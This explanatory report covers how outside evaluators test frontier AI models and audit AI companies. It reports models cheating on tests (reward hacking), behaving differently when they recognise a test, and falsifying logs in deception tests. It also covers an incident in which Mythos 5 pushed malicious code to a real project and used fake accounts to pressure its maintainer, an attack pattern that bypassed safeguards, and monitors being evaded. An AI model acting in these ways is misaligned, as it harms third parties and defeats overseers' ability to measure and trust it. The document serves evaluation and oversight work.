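Outsiders can't answer other questions through a public interface, however many runs they pay for. The interface gives no access to unreleased models, and it doesn't show what data the developer trained the model on or how many other versions it tried and discarded. When an outsider's score is lower than the published one, the developer can always answer that it used a stronger version or a larger budget, as OpenAI could with o3. Only someone who can run that version on that budget can check that claim.

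## What makes a test result repeatable and valid?

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's very different scores for o3 may both be right, because they measure different things. To repeat a test or judge what it proves, an outsider needs to know which claim the tester wanted to support and whether the set-up suited it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) divides the claims that tests support into three kinds: the most a system can do, how two systems compare, and how well safeguards hold. The playbook is a developer's advice on how outsiders should test developers, so it should be read with some care. But much of it runs against OpenAI's short-term interests, since a model is more likely to cross a danger threshold under stronger testing.

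### Three claims, three harnesses

A tester who wants to measure the most a model can do should give it the best harness and the largest budget that a capable user would plausibly have. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The lower score without compaction would mainly have reflected the limits of the harness.

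A comparison between models needs identical tasks, scoring and budgets, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. The same comparison can't also measure the most each model can do. If model A beats model B by 60% to 55% in a plain shared harness, but B beats A by 75% to 65% when each runs in a harness tuned to it, both companies could truthfully claim that their model won.

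METR designed its best-known measure, the time horizon, to compare models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR gives every model the same tasks and chooses from a small set of harnesses. When it expanded the task set and changed its testing software, it retested models on the new setup.

A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic attacker could mount. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that reinserted the pattern at each turn of a long conversation. Finding the attack took six hours, according to OpenAI's system card. A tester who tried only simple prompts might have reported that the safeguards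 held. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but AISI couldn't confirm whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

OpenAI's self-interest is clearest where it suggests using Codex as a shared harness for comparisons. Codex's command-line version is open source, so rivals can inspect it, but OpenAI develops it alongside its own models. A fairer comparison would run each model in both companies' harnesses and in one that neither built.

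OpenAI also says the playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. That leaves a large gap, which includes the misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's own system cards. The test set-up matters at least as much for these rates. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that deception in a test about falsifying logs rose from 3.4% to 21% when the instructions stated the model's goal more forcefully. Without an agreed wording, a tester could choose instructions that produce almost any rate in between.

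### Budgets and versions

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps to attack and the other seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget,

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

and had not levelled off at the largest budget. On such a line, doubling the budget yields about 30% of the gain from multiplying it by ten. Two honest testers whose budgets differ by a factor of two should therefore expect different scores.

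If a model's score is still rising as its token budget grows, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small fixed budget can also hide progress. However, The Decoder reports that extra tokens made no difference on the medical benchmark HealthBench, and that they help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

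OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. For example, if a hacking attempt costs $50 and works 5% of the time, each success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that if they can retry without being caught, so the 5% score alone can be falsely reassuring.

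A model's name may not identify which version was tested. AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that it completed one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, including the earlier checkpoint with the same name. A second tester who knew only the name could have tested the wrong checkpoint and failed to reproduce the result.

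Repeating tests also takes a lot of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need fixing. Repeating each task is useful because models are inconsistent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

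### Five ways a score goes wrong

A perfectly repeatable test can still give the same misleading score every time. OpenAI lists five hazards: contamination, refusals, broken tasks, reward hacking and sandbagging.

Contamination pushes scores up. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the tasks and would solve a share s of the others, its score will be

c + (1 − c) × s.

A model that would otherwise score 50% on a test scores 60% if it has memorised a fifth of the tasks. Testers can look for this contamination by checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before working on it, and by searching the logs for answers it found online. They can also write new tasks, although a lower score on the new tasks may only mean they are harder.

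Refusals lower capability scores, because a model gets no credit for a task it declines, even if it could do it. The tester should report how many tasks the model refused and, where possible, test a version without safeguards. METR (2026) received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

Refusals can make a model look better in a test of misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models refused research tasks, and a model can't sabotage work it doesn't do. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and behaves well on the rest, the 60 clean runs are compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 5%, compared with 3% for 100 clean runs.

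Broken tasks usually lower the score, because a file is missing, for example, or because the scoring rejects correct answers, as in SWE-bench Verified. Some faults raise it instead, such as an answer file left where the model can read it. Tasks that every model fails are worth checking by hand. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a software bug can make a task unsolvable, which a pass rate alone won't reveal. For this reason, AISI also reads the step-by-step records of its tests.

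Reward hacking raises the score, sometimes by a lot. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after it stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the tests. METR searches the records for such cases using keywords, language models and manual review. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

A few decisions of this kind can move the estimate a long way because of how METR calculates it. METR fits a curve to each model's results, of roughly the form

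P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take k = 1 and look only at 16-hour tasks. A success rate of 40% implies a horizon of 10.7 hours, and 60% implies 24 hours. If there are only ten tasks of that length, changing the verdict on two of them more than doubles the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol took this to an extreme. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

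| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving out the cheating runs is less neutral than it sounds because it discarded some of METR's most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Counting them as failures is safer, but it may be too harsh on a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but publishing all three was more useful to readers than publishing only one would have been.

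Testers look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving a model the same questions with and without a reason to do badly. Apollo did this with GPT-5.5, telling it in effect that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the skill or block the model's release. On one task where the model had an incentive to score below 50%, it still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type.

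### When a model recognises the test

GPT-5.5 might have answered honestly in Apollo's test because it recognised that it was being tested. In 52% of the samples in which it had an incentive to do badly, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, and some of the reasoning named a "sandbagging/deception eval". The figure was 0% in the matching samples without the incentive, so the incentive had apparently prompted the suspicion.

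Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples in which the model wrote down no strong suspicion of being tested, it still got at least 99.2% of those samples right. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and calculations based on its written reasoning can't rule out that this happened.

A crowd doesn't shrink when somebody photographs it, but a model that recognises tests can make its misbehaviour look rarer than it is. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of tests. The tester will then measure

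(1 − a) × m.

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 1%, and more runs will only confirm that figure. A tester who knew the share of tests the model recognised could correct for it, but the model's stated suspicions give only a rough guide to that share.

AISI ran into this problem after an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the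 attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model's reasoning had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. To test whether that belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. They also asked it directly about the maintainer in separate copies of the same situation.

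With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen added, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A tester who relied on the model's answers would have predicted its behavior poorly. The replays also have a weakness, because models may notice that someone has altered their earlier messages. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that this could undermine tests of this kind.

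Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
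| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

AISI could not tell whether Anthropic's models had become better behaved after Mythos 5 or better at recognizing an alignment test. The newer models appear to have improved greatly, but they also mentioned the possibility of such a test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples.

The two scores of 0% also have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse if the attack were easier.

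GPT-6 Astra's result could instead overstate the danger. In 89% of samples, its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, and a model that believes nothing is real may attack more readily than it would in ordinary use. Suspecting a simulation and suspecting an alignment test can bias the same measurement in opposite directions, and a single "awareness rate" would hide that difference.

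Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. These included well-known AI researchers, invented employees of the researchers' organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared in an email address and a memory file, as it might in normal use of Anthropic's programming tool.

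The average effects were small. The names of famous AI researchers lowered Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades for other answers by 0.11 points out of 10. Some individual names had larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, lowered confidence by 5 percentage points, and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often. Askell's name lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from several developers, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

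These results don't show that benchmark scores depend on the tester's name. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude to estimate its chance of solving hard problems and didn't ask it to solve them. A shift of one or two points would also be smaller than the sampling error of most tests. But evaluators often work from accounts that carry their organisation's name, and they could cheaply repeat part of a test from ordinary accounts.

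More worryingly, when a model mentions the user's identity or a possible test less often, that is weak evidence that it has stopped noticing them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of the reasoning that Zhong and colleagues examined. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user or the possibility of a test less than 2% of the time, but their behaviour still shifted. Forkast reports a fall in stated awareness in Apollo's tests, from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card gives 22.1% for GPT-5.5, so the rate evidently also depends on the checkpoint and tests used.

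### Sampling real use

One response is to observe models in actual use. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that testers need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Krywko quotes both in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 Scientific American article.

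Chiodo is right that only real use shows how often a released model misbehaves among its actual users. A model in real use also has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. But Steinhardt's objection is decisive for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because there is no real use to sample yet. Sampling also misses rare disasters until one happens, and it requires access to private conversations.

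Records of past conversations can help testers make their tests more realistic. OpenAI drew its 54,218 simulated coding tasks from its staff's real work, so it could test the new model on realistic material before release. Souly and colleagues checked the realism of their tests against records of real deployment. Neither method can include uses that nobody has tried, and the tools are still simulated. But testers can measure how well a model distinguishes simulated from real use, and publish that figure beside the misbehaviour rate.

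### What a report has to contain

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to publish six things, subject to security and confidentiality: the claim, the task content, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for hazards. A second tester with all six could come close to repeating the test.

OpenAI's six items don't cover the people who did the testing. The Audit Cards template from Staufer and colleagues, which draws on 25 earlier papers, covers much of the same technical ground but adds the testers' expertise and background, how they were chosen and paid, what access they had, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the assumptions behind the test and the reasons for each choice. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why such details belong in a report. It discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval before publication,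 which a reader would want to know and the six items don't cover.

The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al., 2025) is narrower, covering tests of dangerous chemical and biological skills, and it puts more weight on interpretation. Under STREAM, a report should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last requirement would make it harder for a developer to change which score counts as dangerous after seeing the result.

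The omissions in OpenAI's list could carry over into industry standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as part of the groundwork for such standards, which the company is also pursuing through the Appia Foundation, a standards body it helped found. Reports that followed a standard based on the playbook alone would be technically thorough but would not disclose who paid for them.

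To see what the full list adds, imagine that a developer announces: "Our model completed 62% of 150 hacking tasks, below the 70% at which we require extra safeguards." That means 93 passes and 57 failures. An outsider reads the logs and finds three problems, none affecting the same task:

| Finding | Score if only this is corrected |
|---|---|
| 12 failures were refusals, and the model could have solved all 12 | 105/150 = 70.0% |
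| 9 passes came from reading an answer file | 84/150 = 56.0% |
| 6 failures were on tasks that nobody could solve | 93/144 = 64.6% |

Removing the refusals and unsolvable tasks and counting the nine shortcuts as failures gives 84 out of 132, or 63.6%. The headline score was nearly right only because its errors happened to cancel out.

The budget matters more here. Suppose the developer allowed 10 million tokens per task, and trial runs suggest that ten times as many would add 10 points. If the score rises with the logarithm of the budget, the model would reach 70% at about 44 million tokens, which a serious attacker could easily afford. The developer could fairly claim that the model stayed below 70% with this harness and budget. But the result doesn't show that the model lacks the skill, which is the claim that matters for the safeguards.

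STREAM's questions would also show that the announcement doesn't explain why 70% is the danger level. Audit Cards would show whether the developer chose the tester and approved the text.

### Public tasks and hidden tasks

A complete report would include the tasks, so that anyone could rerun them and find the broken ones. But publishing them risks contaminating later tests, so Gray Swan keeps its tasks private.

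Having a third party hold the tasks is a reasonable compromise. The custodian would run the same hidden test on every developer's models, let a second evaluator inspect the tasks in confidence, and publish old tasks once it had replaced them. Outsiders could then check the quality of past tests, though not the current one.

Test questions are hard to keep secret because a model has to read them to answer them. When a custodian tests a model over the internet, the questions arrive on the developer's computers. When METR has other companies run openly available models for it, it requires them to retain no data from its private tasks. A custodian would need the same promise from developers, but developers have more to gain from breaking it than those companies do, and the custodian would have trouble confirming that they had kept it.

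The custodian of a test could check for leaks by dividing the tasks at random into two halves, using one half repeatedly and saving the other for a single later test. Random division makes the halves equally hard on average, whereas newly written tasks might be harder or easier than the old ones. With 200 tasks in each half and a score of about 60%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a score more than about 10 points higher on the reused half would suggest a leak. This method would miss smaller leaks, and the saved half loses its value once it has been used.

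The custodian of the hidden tasks also has to be more independent of the companies it tests than Epoch AI was of OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath. It should publish who paid for the tasks, who has seen them and every time it used them, including for tests whose scores a developer would rather not release. If it does, hidden tasks are worth the loss of openness for tests used to decide whether a model needs safeguards. For ordinary product comparisons, public tasks that the benchmark's makers replace often are cheaper and let anyone check the result.

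## What have evaluators been shown inside AI companies?

Outsiders using a public interface cannot see unreleased models, discarded training runs or the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents. To check claims about these, an evaluator needs the company's permission to work inside it. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, has done this repeatedly since 2025, mostly at Anthropic. Each company decides what METR sees and has usually had some control over what METR can publish.

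### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators working inside AI companies can base their conclusions on very different amounts of evidence. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
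| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in unsampled areas, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception involving tampered monitoring or hardware, or collusion between several parties |
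| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Well-studied cryptography and little else | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor tests a model through its programming interface, reads some documents and interviews a few key staff. At AAL-2 the auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads internal records and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

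AAL-3 is not yet feasible, largely because the auditor would need to know that the company had disclosed every large training run. That requires an account of how the company used its chips, and even small gaps matter. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which is 9 million chip-days, and its logs account for 97% of them. At 40% of capacity, the remaining 270,000 chip-days would allow about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Breakdowns and idle time could explain the gap, but to be sure, the auditor would need records that the company couldn't alter.

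AAL-4 has to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. It would need tamper-evident logs throughout the company's data centres, unannounced inspections and several audit teams independent of one another. Auditors would also destroy some chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

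Three METR staff members co-wrote the paper, so METR helped create the scale that others may use to judge its work.

### METR's reviews up to May 2026

METR's early reviews at Anthropic were of risk reports. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and internal materials, answered written questions, and let METR interview staff. This was more access than METR had received for any previous evaluation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

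Having both drafts let METR see what Anthropic planned to redact. An evaluator who gets only the redacted draft can judge whether the visible argument holds, but not whether the redacted parts would undermine it.

METR had the same advantage with Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The version it received included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one (METR, 2026). METR also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from several unreleased tests, so it didn't depend entirely on what Anthropic supplied. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). Publishing only the later review would have hidden any faults Anthropic fixed between versions.

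In May, METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

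The small sample is probably the more serious fault. If 20 employees answered a question and all said no, up to about 14% of the staff could still disagree, and if one of the 20 had left the answer blank, that limit would rise to about 15%. But the miscount did favour Anthropic's conclusion, and if the person who left the blank would have said yes, the result would not have been unanimous.

METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. METR found that Anthropic's report hadn't made the case for its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

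### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report can't show how its practices compare with its rivals'. In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company run without the company's permission. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about how each company controlled its agents. It organised its findings around the agents' means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

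METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could choose which non-public evidence it disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had kept nothing important to its conclusions out of the public report, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise. This promise is useful because it lets readers know when important evidence has been redacted, even though they can't see the evidence itself.

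METR has also tested companies' monitoring systems by attacking them. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Findings like these require less trust than a review of documents, because getting a harmful action past the monitor demonstrates a vulnerability whatever the company claims in its risk report. Finding no vulnerabilities in three weeks would be much weaker evidence that the monitor works.

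### One internal report and a veto

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR had much narrower access than in the four-company pilot. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

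Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes from eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July 2026. Two of the claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that little harm should be expected from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect a high risk. Limited capability will provide less protection as Anthropic improves its models.

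*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes METR's objections. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities as a stand-in for a model's ability to evade internal monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor stand-in because it missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models had since used in real incidents. One incident also fitted a category of hidden misalignment that the report had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on the report's reasoning about similar cases.

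The internal version included examples of past worrying behaviour, and of how the monitors had responded, that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested, and that two routes by which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. The redactions had therefore made the company look safer. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted details and run an end-to-end test attack on the monitoring system.

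Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear uncut. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, and if it blocked a harsher one, they might never know. One harsh review shows that the company will tolerate a good deal of criticism, but not how much would lead it to use its veto.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more access for its 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

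Some of this evidence has no public substitute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using each model. Outsiders who relied only on launch dates would date an advance too late and miss models that the company never released. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

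Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Under other reasonable assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

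The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Brinsa writes, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

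The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was. If, for illustration, the best estimate were 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 37% chance that the true figure exceeded 2, which few readers would guess from "not yet". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On the same day, METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that the public wording had made easy to overlook.

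Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

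A public version with all the evidence would have let other experts test those interpretations. Instead, readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to progress faster. This is a serious argument if rapid progress is itself dangerous, but the redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided any particular one. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second evaluator read the same evidence and report separately whether it supported METR's conclusions.

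The November assessment resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of interviews and internal records. But it fell short in one important way, because METR did not rerun a sample of Anthropic's tests and so had to take the scores of unreleased models largely on trust.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, while METR was still working on that assessment, Amodei proposed that AI companies permanently host outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun doing this with a six-person team from METR. Anthropic has given the team company computers, a place to work and roughly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment staff. It has encouraged employees to speak to team members as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

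Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture (their internal design). It argues that architecture usually has little relevance to risk, and that evaluators who also work with rival companies might accidentally leak it. It is willing to approve exceptions when architecture does matter. It could matter if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitor that reads the written reasoning. But evaluators can hardly request an exception if they haven't been told that the design has changed.

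Anthropic now sorts its agreements with evaluators into three tiers, which 春夏冬's article sets out:

| Tier | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic considers necessary for a narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in specified categories, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
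| 3, currently METR alone | Similar to an employee's, including a view of training and safeguards in operation | As in tier 2 |

Anthropic has therefore given up its veto over METR's embedded work, though it still has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the categories it can redact. METR can publicly say what level of access and information it had. These terms might not have changed the November assessment much, since information that could help rivals might fall into one of those categories anyway. They would at least prevent Anthropic from removing a passage merely because it was non-public.

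Even so, METR's arrangement isn't an AAL-3 audit, which would require access to everything relevant, including the inner workings of every model, and multiple accredited auditors working over several years. A single team that started in October 2026 can't meet those requirements.

Evaluators can sometimes get deep access without working on site. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months on a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known weapons, and a low but considerably more uncertain risk with new ones. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review.

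Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team could rerun a test but would find it hard to reproduce an embedded evaluator's impressions of a company.

### Closeness and capture

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do. The best-known danger of such arrangements is that regulators come to see matters as the industry does, through shared identity, respect for its status and personal relationships rather than bribes. The law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked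 David Beim of Columbia Business School to examine its supervision, and he found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

METR's embedded staff could drift in the same way. After months of working beside Anthropic's safety researchers, they may find the researchers' assumptions natural and hesitate to embarrass people they like. They also know that Anthropic chose to invite them and could stop. METR's funding and social ties to the AI industry add to the concern.

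Working closely with a company helps evaluators because documents leave out much of what they need to know. The October reviewers had only a report, so they could see that its monitoring benchmark was weak but couldn't test the monitors. An evaluator on site can ask an engineer how often people ignore an alert, or learn from a casual remark that a system exists. Employees are also more likely to volunteer a worry to someone they know.

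METR's published work shows little sign of capture so far. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May, questioned its safeguards in October and reported in November that an early warning threshold might already have been crossed. But it did nearly all of this work before the embedded arrangement began, so the work is weak evidence of how the six will judge Anthropic after a year there.

The rules against leaks could make capture worse, because METR colleagues with more distance from Anthropic can't look at the evidence and tell the embedded team that it has become too trusting. Anthropic requires METR to keep the team's work separate from the rest of its staff, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR already restricts information about unreleased models to those directly involved, who discuss them only by code name (METR, 2026). Such caution is reasonable,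 since earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A partial remedy would be to replace some of the team regularly and have newcomers judge the evidence before hearing the others' conclusions. Anthropic also says it eventually wants several tier-3 evaluators, each publishing its own analysis. If they disagreed about the same evidence, readers would learn more than from one team's verdict.

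### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

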